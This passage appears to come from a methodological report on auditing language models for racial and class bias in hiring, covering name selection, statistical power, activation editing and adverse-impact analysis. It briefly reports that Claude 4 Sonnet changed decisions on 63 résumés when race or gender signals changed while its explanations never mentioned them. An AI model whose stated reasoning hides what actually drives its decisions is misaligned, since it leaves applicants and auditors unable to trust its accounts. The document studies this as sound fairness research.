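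In *Selecting Names for Experiments on Ethnic Discrimination*, Baert, Lippens and Van Borm (2022) published their own list of 56 names meant to signal different ethnicities but similar classes. They started with 192 full names from six groups (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and German Americans), using first names popular between 1985 and 1990 so that the applicants would seem similar in age. They then had 190 Americans judge 25 names each.

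The names are matched only loosely on class. Baert and colleagues asked people to label each name as low, working, middle or high class, but selected names by the share of people who chose either "working" or "middle". A name that 90% of people called working-class would score the same as one that 90% called middle-class. Americans tend to place Black-coded names between working and middle class, so the combined category hides much of the class difference that researchers want to remove.

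Baert and colleagues also chose the best names within each group, without requiring the groups to be equally recognisable. On average, respondents assigned the 16 White-coded names to the intended group 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the eight Black-coded names. Only 46% read Marcus McCray as Black, and 54% read Andre Mosley as Black. A study that used these two names could find a small gap because many readers did not think the applicants were Black.

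Matching names on more traits quickly leaves few to choose from. Baert and colleagues had also hoped to match on religion, migrant status and familiarity, but gave up because respondents associated nearly all of the 32 Arab names tested with Islam. Only two struck most respondents as Christian or non-religious.

Even a careful match on class produces an unusual set of applicants, because it has to pair higher-ranked Black-coded names with lower-ranked White-coded ones. The findings may not apply to more typical names, and the matched names may signal race less strongly.

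Chance errors in the ratings can make two groups of names look matched on perceived class when they aren't. Suppose White-coded names average one unit higher than Black-coded names in perceived class, and a researcher picks names from both groups that were rated halfway between the two averages. If a third of the variation in ratings within each group is due to chance, the chosen Black-coded names will tend to have been rated too high and the chosen White-coded names too low. On average, their true ratings are only a third of a unit from their groups' averages, instead of half a unit, so a third of the original class gap remains. Researchers can check for this by having new people rate the chosen names.

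The databases also record people's perceptions of names, which may differ from a model's associations. Crabtree and colleagues advise researchers to use ratings from respondents who resemble the people they plan to study. In an audit, the closest equivalent is to collect ratings from the model under test. The four models that Morla and colleagues tested differed widely in the status they assigned to Black-coded names, so names matched on status for one model may not be matched for another.

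An auditor can ask the model what social class it associates with each name, using separate sessions and several wordings, and keep the names for which the answers match. These answers don't prove that the model uses the same associations when it scores applicants, but they can reveal obvious class differences between names. Vohra and Ravikiran list the lack of such a check among the limits of their audit. They took the names they tested from Elder and Hayes's database, but names from a rated list are not necessarily alike in class.

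### Stating class on the résumé

Researchers can state the applicant's class elsewhere in the application instead of searching for matched names. They put the same evidence of class in both versions of a résumé and change only the name, which lets them use ordinary, easily recognised names. If readers rely on the stated class and stop inferring it from the name, the remaining gap between the two versions is the effect of race at that class.

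Researchers can also compare the gap with and without the statement. If White-coded names have a three-point advantage in acceptance rate on a résumé that says little about class, and a one-point advantage once both applicants have the same stated background, inferred class could account for the other two percentage points. But the gap can also shrink because the added information turns a borderline applicant into a clear acceptance or rejection, which a name is unlikely to change. To rule this out, researchers should check that the overall acceptance rate hasn't changed much.

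The statement may not fully replace the impression the name gives. In the survey that told respondents a named person's degree, they still perceived Black-coded names as lower in class. For example, White-coded names might rank half a standard deviation above Black-coded names in perceived class. If the statement closes 70% of that difference and each standard deviation is worth four points, class still adds 0.6 points to the gap (0.5 × 0.3 × 4). An auditor can measure the remaining difference in perceived class by showing the model the whole application and asking about the applicant's background.

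Each kind of evidence conveys something besides class:

- **Schooling** is also a qualification. Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, studied how models treat candidates' educational background alongside race and gender. A model that prefers one college to another in such a test may be judging likely skill instead of social class. Schooling is therefore better as something to hold constant than as a measure of how a model responds to class.
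- **An address** can signal a neighbourhood's racial make-up as well as its wealth, and the length of the applicant's commute. A Black-coded name with an address in a rich, mostly White suburb may leave a reader less sure that the applicant is Black.
- **Parents' work** says little about the applicant's own ability, which makes it the cleanest signal of class. But American résumés rarely mention it. A researcher could put it in a cover letter, or list a scholarship for the children of factory workers, though an award is also an achievement. The higher-class applicant would need a scholarship of equal standing.

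### Crossing race and class

Matching on class gives the effect of race at one level of class. To learn whether the effect changes with class, Crabtree and colleagues suggest crossing race with class, so that applicants of each race appear at each level. Researchers can set the class level by stating a detail such as the applicant's degree. Or they can choose four groups of names, one for each combination of race (White-coded or Black-coded) and suggested class (higher or lower), and put the same résumés under all four.

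Here is an invented example, in which a model gives these percentages of applicants a positive answer:

| | Higher-class names | Lower-class names | Effect of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-coded names | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| Black-coded names | 61 | 55 | 6 |
| Effect of race | 1 | 3 | |

An audit that took its White-coded names from the higher class and its Black-coded names from the lower class would compare 62 with 55 and report a racial gap of seven points. Most of that gap comes from class, but the share depends on which comparison the researcher makes.

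The points attributed to race and to class depend on which the researcher changes first. White higher-class applicants have a rate of 62. Changing their race lowers it to 61, and then lowering their class brings it to 55, so race accounts for one point and class for six. If the researcher changes class first, the rate falls to 58, and changing race then brings it to 55, so class accounts for four points and race for three.

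Both calculations are correct. They differ because this model penalises lower-class Black applicants by two points more than the sum of the separate penalties for being Black and for being lower-class. A regression that leaves out this interaction would average the two results, giving two points for race and five for class. Those averages are a reasonable summary, but they hide that the race penalty is three times as large among lower-class applicants as among higher-class ones.

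To get a single figure for Black applicants in general, researchers can weight the effect of race in each class by the estimated share of Black applicants in that class. With 40% in the higher class and 60% in the lower, the average effect of race would be 2.2 points (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3).

The calculation assumes that "higher" and "lower" mean the same for both races, which is hard to arrange with names. Suppose a model ignores race entirely and adds five percentage points for each unit of perceived class. If its ratings of the four groups are as follows, it will produce exactly the percentages in the example:

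| Group of names | Perceived class, in units | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| White, higher | 1.0 | 62% |
| White, lower | 0.2 | 58% |
| Black, higher | 0.8 | 61% |
| Black, lower | −0.4 | 55% |

In this case, the "higher-class" Black-coded names seem slightly lower in class than their White-coded counterparts, and the "lower-class" Black-coded names seem much lower. The apparent race effect and interaction are actually effects of class, so researchers need to measure perceived class in all four groups instead of relying on the labels. This imbalance is a realistic risk. Gaddis's 2023 study found that the social background of people with a name changed its perceived class much more for Black-coded names than for White-coded ones.

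Uneven recognition can also distort the results in the example. In Gaddis's survey, respondents recognised the higher-class Black-coded names 59.5% of the time and the lower-class ones 91.8% of the time. If readers recognise the names at those rates and treat the rest as White, the measured gaps of 1 and 3 points correspond to true race effects of about 1.7 points (1 ÷ 0.595) and 3.3 points (3 ÷ 0.918). The measured gaps therefore understate the effect by two-fifths among higher-class applicants but by less than a tenth among lower-class ones.

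Existing name databases may not contain enough variety to fill the four race-by-class groups. Crabtree and colleagues tested ten first names for each of four racial groups in their education and income surveys. Only seven of the 40 names differed significantly from their group's average on perceived education, and five on perceived income. Their separate survey of perceived social class, which used 80 Black-coded and 80 White-coded first names, found a wider range and is a better source of names.

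### Regression on rated race and class

Researchers don't have to sort names into groups. They can use a large number of names, record how Black and how high in class each one seems, and fit an equation such as

positive rate = *a* + *b* × perceived race + *c* × perceived class

Here perceived race is the share of raters who think a person with the name is Black. The coefficient *b* estimates how the positive rate would differ between a name everyone reads as Black and one nobody does, if both seemed equally high in class, and *c* estimates the effect of class at a given perceived race. This approach uses names that have no close match and accounts for Black-coded names that some readers don't recognise.

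The main difficulty is collinearity, the correlation between names' race and class ratings. If every name that seemed Black also seemed poor, researchers could not tell which impression mattered. If the correlation is weaker, they can separate the two effects, but less precisely than if the ratings were unrelated. With a correlation of *r*, they need about 1/(1 − *r*²) times as many names to estimate the effect of race with the same precision. In Johfre's survey, the correlation between a name's perceived race and perceived parental education was 0.67, which implies 1.8 times as many names. A correlation of 0.9 would require more than five times as many.

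The 100 Black-coded names in the validated set combine ten first names with ten surnames. If first names produce most of the class signal, a regression on all 100 names has little more information about class than a regression on the ten first names alone.

Chance errors in the class ratings cause the same problem in regression as in matching. Suppose a model ignores race, and class alone gives White-coded names an advantage of three points. If a third of the variation in class ratings within each group is noise, the regression will underestimate the effect of class by a third and attribute the missing point to race. Collecting more ratings per name reduces this error, but adding more names with equally noisy ratings doesn't. Noise in the race ratings can instead make class look responsible for part of a racial preference.

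The equation also assumes that a straight-line relationship holds for combinations of race and class that no name may represent. If no Black-coded names suggest an upper-class background, the regression will still estimate how a language model would treat an upper-class Black applicant, based on how it treats other applicants. A researcher using matching would notice the gap because they would find no pairs. Researchers who use regression can first plot the names by perceived race and class, then limit their conclusions to the range where the groups overlap.

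Ratings from the model under test have an advantage here because an auditor can collect them for thousands of names at little cost. But the question must be one that the model answers differently for different names. If the model never rates a name as lower in status, as Qwen never did when Morla and colleagues asked, the regression has no variation to use. Asking the model to divide 100 points among several status levels, as Abdullah X did, gives a finer measure.

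The equation holds perceived class constant, so *b* also leaves out any penalty applicants face because a reader thinks they are Black and therefore poor. Crabtree and colleagues compare this to post-treatment bias, the error of controlling for something the treatment has changed. They note that matching names on class raises the same problem, since it preserves the whole effect of race only if perceptions of race don't cause perceptions of class.

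### Names of different class within one race

Researchers who mainly want to know whether class matters can leave out the racial comparison and give the same résumé to two applicants of the same race whose names suggest different classes, such as Jabari and DaQuan. If a model associates the names with different classes but still treats the applicants alike, class is unlikely to explain much of its gap between Black-coded and White-coded names.

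Researchers can also use the result to adjust an ordinary audit. Suppose a model accepts applicants with lower-class Black-coded names one percentage point less often than those with higher-class Black-coded names, and the two sets differ by one standard deviation in perceived class. If the Black-coded and White-coded names in the main audit differ by half a standard deviation in perceived class, class probably accounts for about half a percentage point of the gap. This assumes that class has the same effect on applicants of both races, so the test is worth repeating with White-coded names.

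DaQuan is probably easier to recognise as Black than Jabari, so here too uneven recognition can look like an effect of class. Giving both applicants a surname such as Washington should help, but researchers still need to confirm that readers, or the model, recognise both names as Black equally often.

Auditors should also choose names by perceived class instead of by mothers' education in birth records, because the two measures can disagree. In the 2004 experiment's records, mothers of children named Jamal were relatively well educated, but Landgrave and Weller's respondents often perceived the name as working-class.

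Abdullah X's experiment with Chilean surnames is the most complete use of this design with a language model. In an earlier phase, GPT-5.4 Mini's associations did not carry over to its decisions. The model rated elite surnames about 17 points higher out of 100 than common ones for attending a prestigious university, but its scores for academic applicants with the two types of surname differed by only 0.002 points across 2,000 prompts.

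In the main study, Abdullah X also moved the names from the applicant's record to the file's metadata, to check whether models were ignoring surnames only where an auditor would expect to find them. Again, no difference between elite and common surnames was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Altering how a model represents race

With a language model, researchers can intervene after the model has read the name. Each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Information such as an applicant's race often corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations, so that moving them along it makes the model act as if the applicant were more likely to be Black or White. Researchers with access to a model's internals can find that direction and cancel differences along it.

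In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this method to hiring decisions. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked models whether each candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. Some prompts also described the culture of a real company, such as Meta or General Motors, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

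The models showed little bias with the simple prompts. When the details were added, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and any bias favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11. Adding the description of Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but came back when the prompt also said the job was highly selective.

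Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity had encouraged the preference, so they deleted those passages. The gaps stayed about the same size. The models' explanations did not help identify the cause either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signals changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

These results don't separate race from class. One published example compares Tamika Williams with Todd Baker. Both first names come from the 2004 experiment, so they could signal class as well as race.

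To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open-weight models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. They first ran each model on a separate set of artificial scenarios that varied the race or gender of the people described. At each layer, they calculated the difference between the average activations for the Black and White versions. They scaled each component of this difference by how much it normally varies and normalized the result to length one, which gave the race direction, *u*. They also found the midpoint, *m*, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.

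When the model later read a résumé, they replaced each activation *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*

The term *v*·*u* is the activation's position along the race direction. If White versions average 1 and Black versions average 3, the midpoint is 2. Activations at 3.4 and 0.7 would both move to 2, and their components at right angles to the direction would not change. Karvonen and Marks did this for every token at every layer, for both race and gender.

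The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all cases. It worked on real résumés even though the direction came from artificial scenarios. Nguyen and Tan had tried a related method on smaller models earlier in 2025. Their method removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in three models and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. Gemma's average acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, which Karvonen and Marks attribute mainly to the correction of bias. This explanation seems incomplete. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising White candidates to the level of Black candidates would add only 6 points to the average, and closing the generally smaller gender gap would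 add less. The edit probably changed how the model judged candidates of every group.

The direction may include class, so removing the bias does not show that race caused it. The direction is the average difference between people with Black and White signals, so it captures whatever the model associates with that difference. If the model associates the Black-coded names with lower-class people, part of the direction will point towards lower class.

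Suppose, as a simplification, that a model represents names on only two dimensions, race and class, and that Black-coded names are 4 units away from White-coded names on race and 3 units away on class. The unit vector between the two groups then has a race component of 0.8 and a class component of 0.6. Cancelling differences along this direction removes the difference between the groups on both dimensions. The model would therefore stop showing a gap whether it had been responding only to race or only to class.

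In this example, an edit aimed at race would also weaken the model's response to class, even among applicants of the same race. If two White applicants differ by one unit of class, the edit removes about a third of that difference, leaving 0.64 units. It also creates a difference of 0.48 units between them on race, although both are White.

Karvonen and Marks have some evidence that the direction captures more than the class signal of particular names. They replaced the names on the résumés with membership of a college's alumni network, either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and intervening on the direction found in the artificial scenarios greatly reduced that preference too. Karvonen and Marks chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same cities, so class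 is a less likely explanation here than it is for names. They acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region and academic focus.

A more direct test would also find a class direction. Researchers could do this by comparing people of the same race whose stated family backgrounds differ, and could find the race direction from names that the model associates with the same class. They would then cancel each direction separately. If cancelling the race direction closed the gap between Black-coded and White-coded names but cancelling the class direction left it unchanged, the gap would probably come from race. If each edit closed the gap on its own, the two directions would overlap too much to divide the gap between them.

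Researchers would also need to check what each edit removes. After cancelling the race direction, they could give the model two résumés that differ only in the parents' occupations, and see whether its scores differ as much as before. Karvonen and Marks edited only race and gender, so the effect on class remains unknown. Outside auditors can run such tests only on models with public weights. For a commercial model available only through its developer's servers, they have to change the names and résumés instead.

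## How many names an audit needs

Every name-swap audit tests a limited list of names, which restricts what it can show about a racial group. An auditor can cheaply send a language model a million prompts, but if they contain only five Black-coded and five White-coded names, they show only how the model treats those ten. Testing each name on more résumés makes its result more precise but provides no information about names that aren't on the list.

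### Sampling error from names

Suppose a model ignores race but accepts some names slightly more often than others, perhaps because some are rare or have a famous bearer. Two groups of five names would then usually have different acceptance rates by luck. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the true acceptance rates among names in one group, and *k* the number of names per group. The average of *k* names has a variance of *s*²/*k*, and the difference between two such averages has twice that variance. The part of the standard error that comes from names is therefore

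√(2*s*²/*k*)

If *s* is 2 percentage points, the standard error from the choice of names is about 1.26 points with five names per group and 0.45 with 40, however many résumés the auditor runs. With a million prompts and a 50% acceptance rate, an auditor who treated every answer as independent would calculate a standard error of only 0.1 points and a margin of error of about 0.2. With five names per group, a margin that allowed for the choice of names would be nearly 3 points.

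The table assumes the same *s* and an unlimited number of prompts. Its last column gives the chance that an audit would find a statistically significant gap if the true gap were two points.

| Names per group | Standard error from names | 95% margin of error | Chance of detecting a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.26 | 2.9 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.9 | 56% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 1.3 | 87% |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 99% |

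Psychologists face the same limit when they show many people a few words or faces. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that if the number of words or faces is fixed, recruiting more participants raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a ceiling that can be far below 100%.

As a rule of thumb, an audit needs about 16*s*²/*g*² names per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of *g* points. Many recent models show gaps of less than a point. Detecting a gap of 0.7 points would take about 130 names per group if *s* were 2 points, but only about ten if *s* were half a point.

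Auditors therefore need to estimate *s*, which seems to vary a lot between audits. *Auditing a Moving Target* calculated the average amount GPT-4.1 invested in founders with each name. Among names of the same origin and gender, these averages had a standard deviation of €4,643. Random variation in the answers alone would have produced €2,677. Subtracting the variances leaves a true spread of about €3,800, or 3% of the average investment. Vohra and Ravikiran found a spread between names of only 0.004 standard deviations of the outcome.

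When the list is short, one name with unusual ratings can create an apparent group difference. Young and Matthews used two names per group in part of their study of pain treatment, and the White men were Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. On a scale from 0 to 10, one small model, Gemma 3 12B, rated the pain of patients from the other seven groups 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the model would have seemed to rate White men's pain lower.

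Auditors should count first names and surnames separately. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem and colleagues gave everyone in a racial group the same surname, so *k* was 40 for first names but only one for surnames. The study's data can't show how much the results would change with another surname.

### Names as random effects

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes a thought experiment about this mistake. Two researchers each pick some nouns and verbs at random and test people on them. One finds that people score higher on the nouns, the other finds that they score higher on the verbs, and both results are statistically significant. Each result holds for the words that researcher chose but doesn't generalise to nouns and verbs as a whole. The psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973.

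The usual remedy is to treat names as random effects, that is, as a sample from a larger set of names. The statistical model gives each name its own adjustment, estimates how much these adjustments vary, and includes that variation in the uncertainty of the estimated race effect. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) notes that psychology and linguistics have largely moved to these mixed-effects models.

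These models can be unreliable with short lists of names. Each name signals only one race, so variation between names may be hard to separate from a difference between groups. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's analyses, the model attributed so much variation to names that the interval became five times wider, although the sample was four times larger. They switched to a simpler regression that did not treat names as a sample. Strictly, their final limit on the ranking penalty for Black-coded names therefore applies only to the names they tested, though the small spread they had found suggests that other names might have given similar results.

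An auditor can also cluster by name, which means treating all the answers for one name as related. The simplest way is to average the answers for each name and compare the five Black-coded averages with the five White-coded ones, as if the audit had ten observations.

*Auditing a Moving Target* uses a more elaborate version, the wild cluster bootstrap, because ordinary clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. The researcher fitted a model that assumed no effect, then created 1,999 artificial datasets by randomly reversing the sign of the model's errors, using the same sign for all of a name's answers. The *p*-value is the share of artificial datasets with an effect at least as strong as the one in the real data.

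Clustering the answers by name made a large difference to the results. GPT-4.1 favoured founders with French names over White Americans by 0.30 standard deviations in September 2025, but not at all a year later. The change was highly significant after correction when each of the 5,400 answers per run was treated as independent (*p* < 0.001), but not when the answers were clustered by the 36 names, only six of which were French (*p* = 0.13).

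Clustering reduces precision less when researchers vary a feature within each name. In the same study, every founder's name appeared with every university, so differences between names largely cancelled out of the comparison between universities. No audit can vary race within a name, because the race changes only when the name does.

A simpler check is to leave out one name at a time and recalculate the gap. If a name's acceptance rate is four points above its group's average, removing it lowers that average by one point in a list of five but by only 0.1 points in a list of 40. Dropping one founder's name reversed the direction of at least one comparison between origins in 13 of the study's 16 runs, although all of these differences were small. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, no removal changed a main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

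This check can reveal that one name drives a result, but passing it doesn't show that the list is long enough. The check can't show how the model would treat untested names, or detect a problem shared by the whole list, such as Black-coded names that all suggest a lower class.

### When a fixed list is enough

An auditor can treat the names as fixed if the question concerns only those names. For example, an employer may want to know whether an updated model treats a set of test applicants the same way the old one did. Gao's comparison of 14 models can be read as a result about the names on its list. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the White-coded names and several later models favoured the Black-coded ones, even if other names would have given different results. A fixed list also makes sense if it includes every name of interest, such as the names of everyone who applied for a job.

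The auditor can then no longer generalize to Black-coded names as a whole, but a precise result can still show that a model rejects people called Lakisha or Jamal too often.

Choosing similar names reduces *s*, so the audit needs fewer names, but it also narrows the claim the audit can support. Judd and colleagues make the same point about experiments in which researchers edit facial hair and other distinctive features out of photographs. The results become more precise but may not apply to ordinary faces. Likewise, results from names matched closely on perceived class may not apply to other names.

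Random effects can't fully solve this problem, because auditors rarely draw names at random. If they pick only the names that signal race most strongly, the standard error applies to other names chosen the same way, but not to names like Joshua that signal race less strongly.

### Giving each group the same applications

An auditor can test a language model with more names without sending more requests, by rotating 40 names across the résumés instead of running the same five on every résumé. Young and Matthews used this approach in the second part of their study, spreading ten first names per group across 50 medical cases and comparing the groups on the same case.

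Rotation can go wrong by giving one group stronger applications, as happened when Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether rewording the instructions changed their results. Their schedule assigned each application a fixed set of names, and the number of applications shared a common factor with the pattern of assignment.

Suppose an auditor pairs 12 applications with 40 names by going through both lists in order, returning to the start of each list when it runs out. Both numbers are divisible by four, so the first application gets only the first, fifth, ninth name and so on. If the names repeat in the order White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, the first application gets only White-coded names.

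Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule assigned weaker applications to Black-coded names, which explains the apparent penalty of 0.32 rating points under one reworded instruction. When they compared the effect of the wording on the same applications, the penalty shrank to 0.01, with a 95% range from −0.07 to +0.06. They then reassigned the names so that every application had the same number of names from each group, and again found no effect.

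Adding names to the faulty schedule wouldn't have fixed the problem, and leaving out one name at a time probably wouldn't have revealed it, because the remaining names in the group would still have had weaker applications. Auditors can catch the error by comparing the average quality of the applications assigned to each group. In Vohra and Ravikiran's main test, which paired every application with every name, the averages were identical.

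### Measuring the noise floor

Identical requests can get different answers, and this noise floor is a separate source of error. For yes-or-no decisions, an auditor can measure it by sending each request twice and counting the share of pairs whose answers differ. If a model randomly returns yes to an application half the time, 50% of pairs will differ. If it returns yes 10% of the time, 18% will.

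The noise can persist even at a temperature of zero. Morla and colleagues sent three identical requests at that setting to a model running on their own computer and got two different decisions. They attribute this to small differences in how the hardware groups requests and rounds numbers.

Researchers can often set a seed, a number that determines a model's random choices. Two answers for different names with the same seed may agree more often than two answers for the same name with different seeds, which would make the comparison with the floor unfair.

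Young and Matthews tested a Mistral model that decided whether to recommend a strong opioid. Its decision changed in 16.0% of pairs with the same name and different seeds, but in only 8.6% of pairs with different names and the same seed, which makes changing the name seem less disruptive than keeping it. When both the name and the seed differed, the decision changed in 18.9% of pairs, slightly more often than when only the seed differed.

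Repeats on a single day can also miss slower variation. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks with the same prompts and settings. The change remained significant after clustering by name. An auditor who wants to describe a model's behaviour over several months should therefore repeat some requests on different dates.

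### Comparing more than two groups

Audits with several groups often report the range, the highest group's score minus the lowest's. Morla and colleagues first compared this range with the difference between two identical runs. That comparison makes the disparity look larger than it is, because adding a score can widen a range but never narrow it.

For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, two draws differ by 1.128σ on average, while the gap between the highest and lowest of six draws averages 2.534σ, about 2.25 times as much. If the standard deviation is four points, two identical runs will differ by about 4.5 points on average and six groups will span about 10.1, even when the model ignores the names.

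The inflation grows with the number of groups, from 1.5 for three to 1.82 for four and 2.73 for ten. Yes-or-no decisions have a similar problem. If a model answers yes 10% of the time, a set of six answers will include both a yes and a no 2.6 times as often as a pair will.

To correct the comparison, Morla and colleagues used repeated requests to estimate the range that noise alone would produce in six draws for each profile, and divided the observed range by that estimate. Before the correction, 32 of 40 results across hiring, lending and medical triage were above the supposed noise floor. Afterwards only ten were, mostly from Llama-3.1-8B, which often repeated its answers so exactly that the estimated floor was close to zero.

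A randomisation test does not use a noise floor. If the group labels make no difference, every arrangement of the labels across a profile's six scores is equally likely. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels within each profile, calculated each group's average score across profiles, and recorded the range of those averages. They did this 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled range was at least as large as the real one. Shuffling within profiles keeps a strong candidate's scores together, and the test doesn't assume that noise follows a bell curve.

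The test has to use the range of the group averages, not the range within each profile. If a profile's six scores run from 61 to 70, their range is nine points however the labels are shuffled.

The two methods can disagree because one compares the spread of group scores with noise, while the other tests whether the groups' order is consistent. Claude Sonnet's hiring scores varied no more across groups than noise would predict, but the groups' order was consistent enough for the randomisation test to give a corrected *p*-value of 0.003. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked for reasoning first, the spread was almost twice the expected noise, but there was no consistent order (*p* = 0.67).

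The randomisation test doesn't solve the problem of having few names. Morla's benchmark has five names per group, and each can appear with several profiles, so one unusual name could make its group look different. An auditor who has tested every name on the same profiles could instead shuffle the names between two groups, keeping each name's results together. Ten names can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is about 0.008.

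With three names per group, there are only 20 ways to divide the six names between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value in a two-sided permutation test is 0.10. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, used three men's and three women's first names for each ethnic group. With this test, a difference between the audit's Black and White men's names could never be significant at the 0.05 level, however large it was.

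### What a null result can exclude

An audit may find no significant gap because the model is fair or because the audit can't detect the gap. Researchers can check for the second problem by planting a disparity of known size in the data and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 in their triage rankings, the analysis recovered 0.48 and 0.19. It recovered 0.08 of a planted 0.10 and 0.03 of a planted 0.05, but in both cases the 95% range included zero. The analysis can therefore find large disparities, but the check doesn't show that it can reliably find ones as small as those in recent audits. The check also doesn't show whether the model noticed the names, because the researchers added the disparities directly to the rankings.

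An equivalence test checks more directly whether a gap is too small to matter. The auditor chooses in advance the smallest gap that would matter, called the margin, and tests whether the data rule out gaps at least that large in either direction. At the usual 5% level, they do if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin for rankings at 0.067 places, the largest ranking disparity in the charitable-aid study they were following up. With their first 150 sets of hiring candidates, they could not rule out a difference of up to 0.174 places, so the test failed, but it passed with the full 750 sets. They decided to collect the extra sets after seeing the first result, so the pass is weaker evidence than it would be if they had fixed the sample size in advance.

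The choice of margin can determine the conclusion. Young and Matthews made 238 comparisons of how often models offered an opioid on the 50 cases. The rates were equivalent within ten percentage points in 229 of them, but within five points in only 170. An auditor who chose the margin after seeing the data could make almost any null result look reassuring.

For hiring, a natural margin is the 2.1-point callback gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large employers. To rule out a gap that large for Black-coded and White-coded names in general, the interval has to include the sampling error from names. With five names per group and an *s* of two points, the 90% interval would extend about 2.4 points either side of the estimate. Even an audit that found a gap of exactly zero could not then rule out a 2.1-point gap, no matter how many résumés it used. With 40 names per group, the interval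 could extend as little as 0.7 points either side.

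## Audits based on real applicants, and what the law asks

If real applicants have stated their race, auditors can compare how often a screening tool selects people from each group without using a list of names. The researchers' choice of names can't distort the result, and the audit includes Black applicants with names like Joshua or Ashley, whom name-swap audits usually leave out. But real applicants also differ in schooling, experience and much else, so auditors can't tell from a gap in selection rates alone what caused it.

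### Selection rates at 156 employers

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other firms. The records cover 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The pymetrics tool assessed applicants by their results in online games, not by their names or résumés. The games were designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained an algorithm to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The algorithm then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Because the tool was not a language model, the study is useful as an example of the method but provides no direct evidence about language models.

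Bommasani and colleagues looked for adverse impact, a markedly lower selection rate for one group, whatever the cause. They followed the guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 indicates adverse impact. The researchers also required the difference in rates to be statistically significant.

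Across all positions together, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio was below 0.8, which agreed with the company's own earlier analysis. But US guidelines apply the test to each job, so the researchers repeated it position by position. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. (A summary of the study, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to such positions. The paper puts that share at 30.7%.)

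Pooling results across jobs can hide adverse impact because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for each of two jobs. For a sales job, a tool recommends 70 of the Black applicants and 50 of the White ones. For an accounting job, it recommends 30 of the Black applicants and 50 of the White ones. The tool recommends 50% of each group overall, but the impact ratio for Black applicants to the accounting job is 0.6 (30% divided by 50%).

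The 25.87% is the share of applications sent to positions with adverse impact, and the tool recommended many of those applications. If it had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed, or about 7% of all those they sent.

Some ratios may have fallen below 0.8 by chance, because the rule compares each group with whichever group happened to do best. The significance test and a correction for testing many positions reduce this problem. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would be 17.6%. About 62% of applicants didn't report belonging to one of the four racial groups studied, so the researchers expect that they missed some adverse impact. The applicants also came from many countries, so the study used the American rule as a common yardstick,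 even where it didn't legally apply.

Real records can also show what happens to one person at several employers. Among applicants who applied to ten positions, the tool rejected 4% every time, more than would be expected if its decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess when they reanalysed the 2022 field experiment on large companies. If many employers used the same language model, its response to a name could similarly affect an applicant at each of them.

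### Why the gap doesn't identify its cause

Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. They could not tell from the records whether the algorithms favoured people who resembled an employer's existing staff or the groups differed in traits that mattered for the work.

Using real applicants also doesn't separate race from class, because racial groups may differ in family background. Suppose a tool ignores race but recommends 60% of applicants from better-off families and 40% of those from poorer ones. If 70% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants come from better-off families, the tool will recommend 54% of White applicants and 48% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.89, even though race had no effect on any decision.

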